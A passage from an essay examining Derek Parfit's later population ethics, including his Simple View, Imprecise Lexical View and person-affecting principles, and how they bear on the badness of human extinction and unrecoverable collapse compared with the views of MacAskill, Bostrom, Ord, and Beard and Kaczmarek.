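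But he also leaves room for the objection that people now alive have a prior claim on us. Suppose Jack is about to die at 70. We can either give him one more year or ensure that the next person born is someone who will live to 80 instead of someone else who will live to 60. Parfit thinks the second would be the better outcome, but finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack. Similarly, we might owe existing people lesser benefits before we owe future people greater ones (pages 148 and 149). He warns that if every generation reasoned like this, they might "together wreck the Earth". He doesn't say how far the priority of existing people extends, so the paper supports a duty not to neglect extinction but doesn't establish that preventing it comes first.

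### Are more happy lives better?

In 1984 Parfit could not say how to value extra lives. By 2014 he was presenting an answer to effective altruists at All Souls, his Oxford college, as recorded in his notes, *How we can avoid the repugnant conclusion* (Parfit 2014). He published it in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit 2016), where he defends what he calls the *Simple View*. On this view, anyone whose life is worth living makes the world better in one way by existing, and the combined value of such lives has no upper limit.

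That is a large step towards the total view. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit adds that enough people with a high quality of life would be better than any number of people whose lives, though worth living, are in certain ways much less good. He calls the combination the *Imprecise Lexical View*, where "lexical" means that no quantity of the lesser good can match enough of the greater one.

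The usual objection is that we can get from wonderful lives to barely tolerable ones in many small steps, each of which adds so many people that it seems an improvement. Parfit replies that such comparisons are imprecise, so a long series of changes can end somewhere much worse even if no single change is for the worse. For example, being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, but being the less successful writer is clearly worse than being the more successful one.

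This gives Parfit a reply to MacAskill's argument that the Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid. Parfit describes a similar case that starts with some number of people at welfare level 100. The first change raises them all to 200 and adds a million times as many people at level 1. The second puts everyone at level 2. Parfit accepts the first change and rejects the second. He stipulates that at level 2 there would be no art or science, no deep love or friendship, and no morally good people, and he thinks that more welfare, shared more equally, would not make up for that.

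A version with smaller changes is much harder for Parfit. Some people live at level 101 and a million times as many live at 95. If everyone were at 99 instead, each of the best-off would lose 2 and each of the others would gain 4, so the gains would be two million times the losses. Parfit has to deny that this is an improvement. He admits that the denial isn't plausible in itself, but accepts it because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe. Many people will feel surer that the change is an improvement. *Imprecise lexical superiority and the slightly less repugnant conclusion* (2018) adds that his view still implies something nearly identical to the conclusion he wanted to escape.

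Parfit was in one respect more favorable to adding lives than MacAskill is. MacAskill's low critical level implies that adding lives with wellbeing just above zero makes the world worse. Parfit wrote about views of this kind that he "cannot see how this view could be true".

In the 2017 paper, Parfit explains why it would be a loss if future people never existed. Following McMahan, he holds that existence can benefit people. One outcome can therefore be worse than another because it benefits the people in it less than the other would have benefited different people. He thinks this solves the Non-Identity Problem and makes it possible to condemn extinction without an impersonal principle.

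According to Parfit's *Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more.

| Choice | Total benefit | Benefit to each person | Parfit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| N people at 100, or 2N people at 50 | The same | Twice as great in the first | The first is better |
| 2N people at 100, or N people at 100 | Twice as great in the first | The same | The first is better |
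| N people at 100, or 2N people at 75 | 1.5 times as great in the second | A third greater in the first | Hard to decide |
| 1 million people at 1,000, or 100 billion at 1 | 100 times as great in the second | 1,000 times as great in the first | The first is better |

Parfit never applies the two parts separately to his own example of thousand-year lives, where they favour opposite outcomes. Suppose either that eight billion people each live a thousand years and humanity then ends, or that humanity survives and 10¹⁶ people each live a century. If every year is an equal benefit, survival gives people 125,000 times as much in total but only a tenth as much each. Parfit says that much greater benefits to all outweigh slightly greater benefits to each, but a tenfold difference isn't slight. His verdict that ending history would be very much worse depends on a weighting that he had only begun to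 work out. The war that kills everyone is an easier case, because its victims also lose years of their own lives.

Parfit came to accept that more happy lives make an outcome better in one way, without limit. But he never accepted that the total decides which outcome is better overall, an assumption Bostrom makes when he multiplies centuries by populations.

### Theory X in a broken world

Parfit hoped to say more about what matters in a fourth volume of *On What Matters*, which would have rewritten the part of *Reasons and Persons* on future generations. No version of it seems to survive. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek try to reconstruct the view he was developing, and argue that his late principles together meet the tests he had set for Theory X. According to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard came to existential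 risk through Parfit's work on future generations, first choosing it as a thesis subject and then finding a job in population ethics at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that Theory X supports the 1984 ranking, mainly because extinction would end what Parfit called the best things in life, such as the best creative work and relationships. These are close to the ideal goods. Parfit had never said which of his two groups he belonged to, but on this reading he ended up closer to the group that values more than the sum of happiness.

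Beard and Kaczmarek then change the example. A nuclear war kills 99% of people, the survivors get through a very long winter in small tribes, and their descendants live for millions of years with lives only just worth living. Extinction would still mean losing an enormous amount of well-being. But no amount of that well-being could equal the best things in life, which the war has already destroyed, so the difference between peace and the war is now greater than the difference between the war and extinction. Parfit's principles thus give a reason to treat an unrecoverable collapse much like extinction, as Bostrom and Ord do. The case is Beard and Kaczmarek's, however, and they say Parfit never explicitly stated the idea behind it. His warning about wrecking the Earth comes close, but he doesn't say the damage would be permanent.

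Parfit also does not estimate the probability of extinction in any of these later remarks. In the first volume of *On What Matters*, he explains that when only the number of lives saved matters, we should multiply the number of lives an act might save by its chance of saving them. He allows that we might have reasons to give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. Otherwise he prefers imaginary cases in which everyone knows the facts.

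Probability is awkward for a lexical view. If the best things in life outrank any amount of ordinary well-being, even a tiny chance of losing them seems to outrank everything else. Beard and Kaczmarek consider a proposal that caps the value of ordinary well-being, say at 10, and gives one of the best things a value of 20. A 25% risk of losing it then lowers the expected value by 5, which enough ordinary well-being could make up for. But three such risks in succession lower it by about 11.6, which no amount could make up for, so we might accept each gamble separately and still have to reject all three together. The cap also contradicts the Simple View. They suggest instead that as the chance of keeping a higher good falls, its value becomes more comparable to that of lesser goods. The idea is promising, as they say, but they don't put numbers on it, so we can't use it to work out what cutting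 the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth.

Parfit didn't mention AI in any of these remarks. He wrote of "descendants or successors" and of "supra-humans" who might achieve goods we cannot now imagine. Those words could cover machines, but he gave no view on whether machines could carry on what he valued, or on how bad it would be if they took control while people were still alive.
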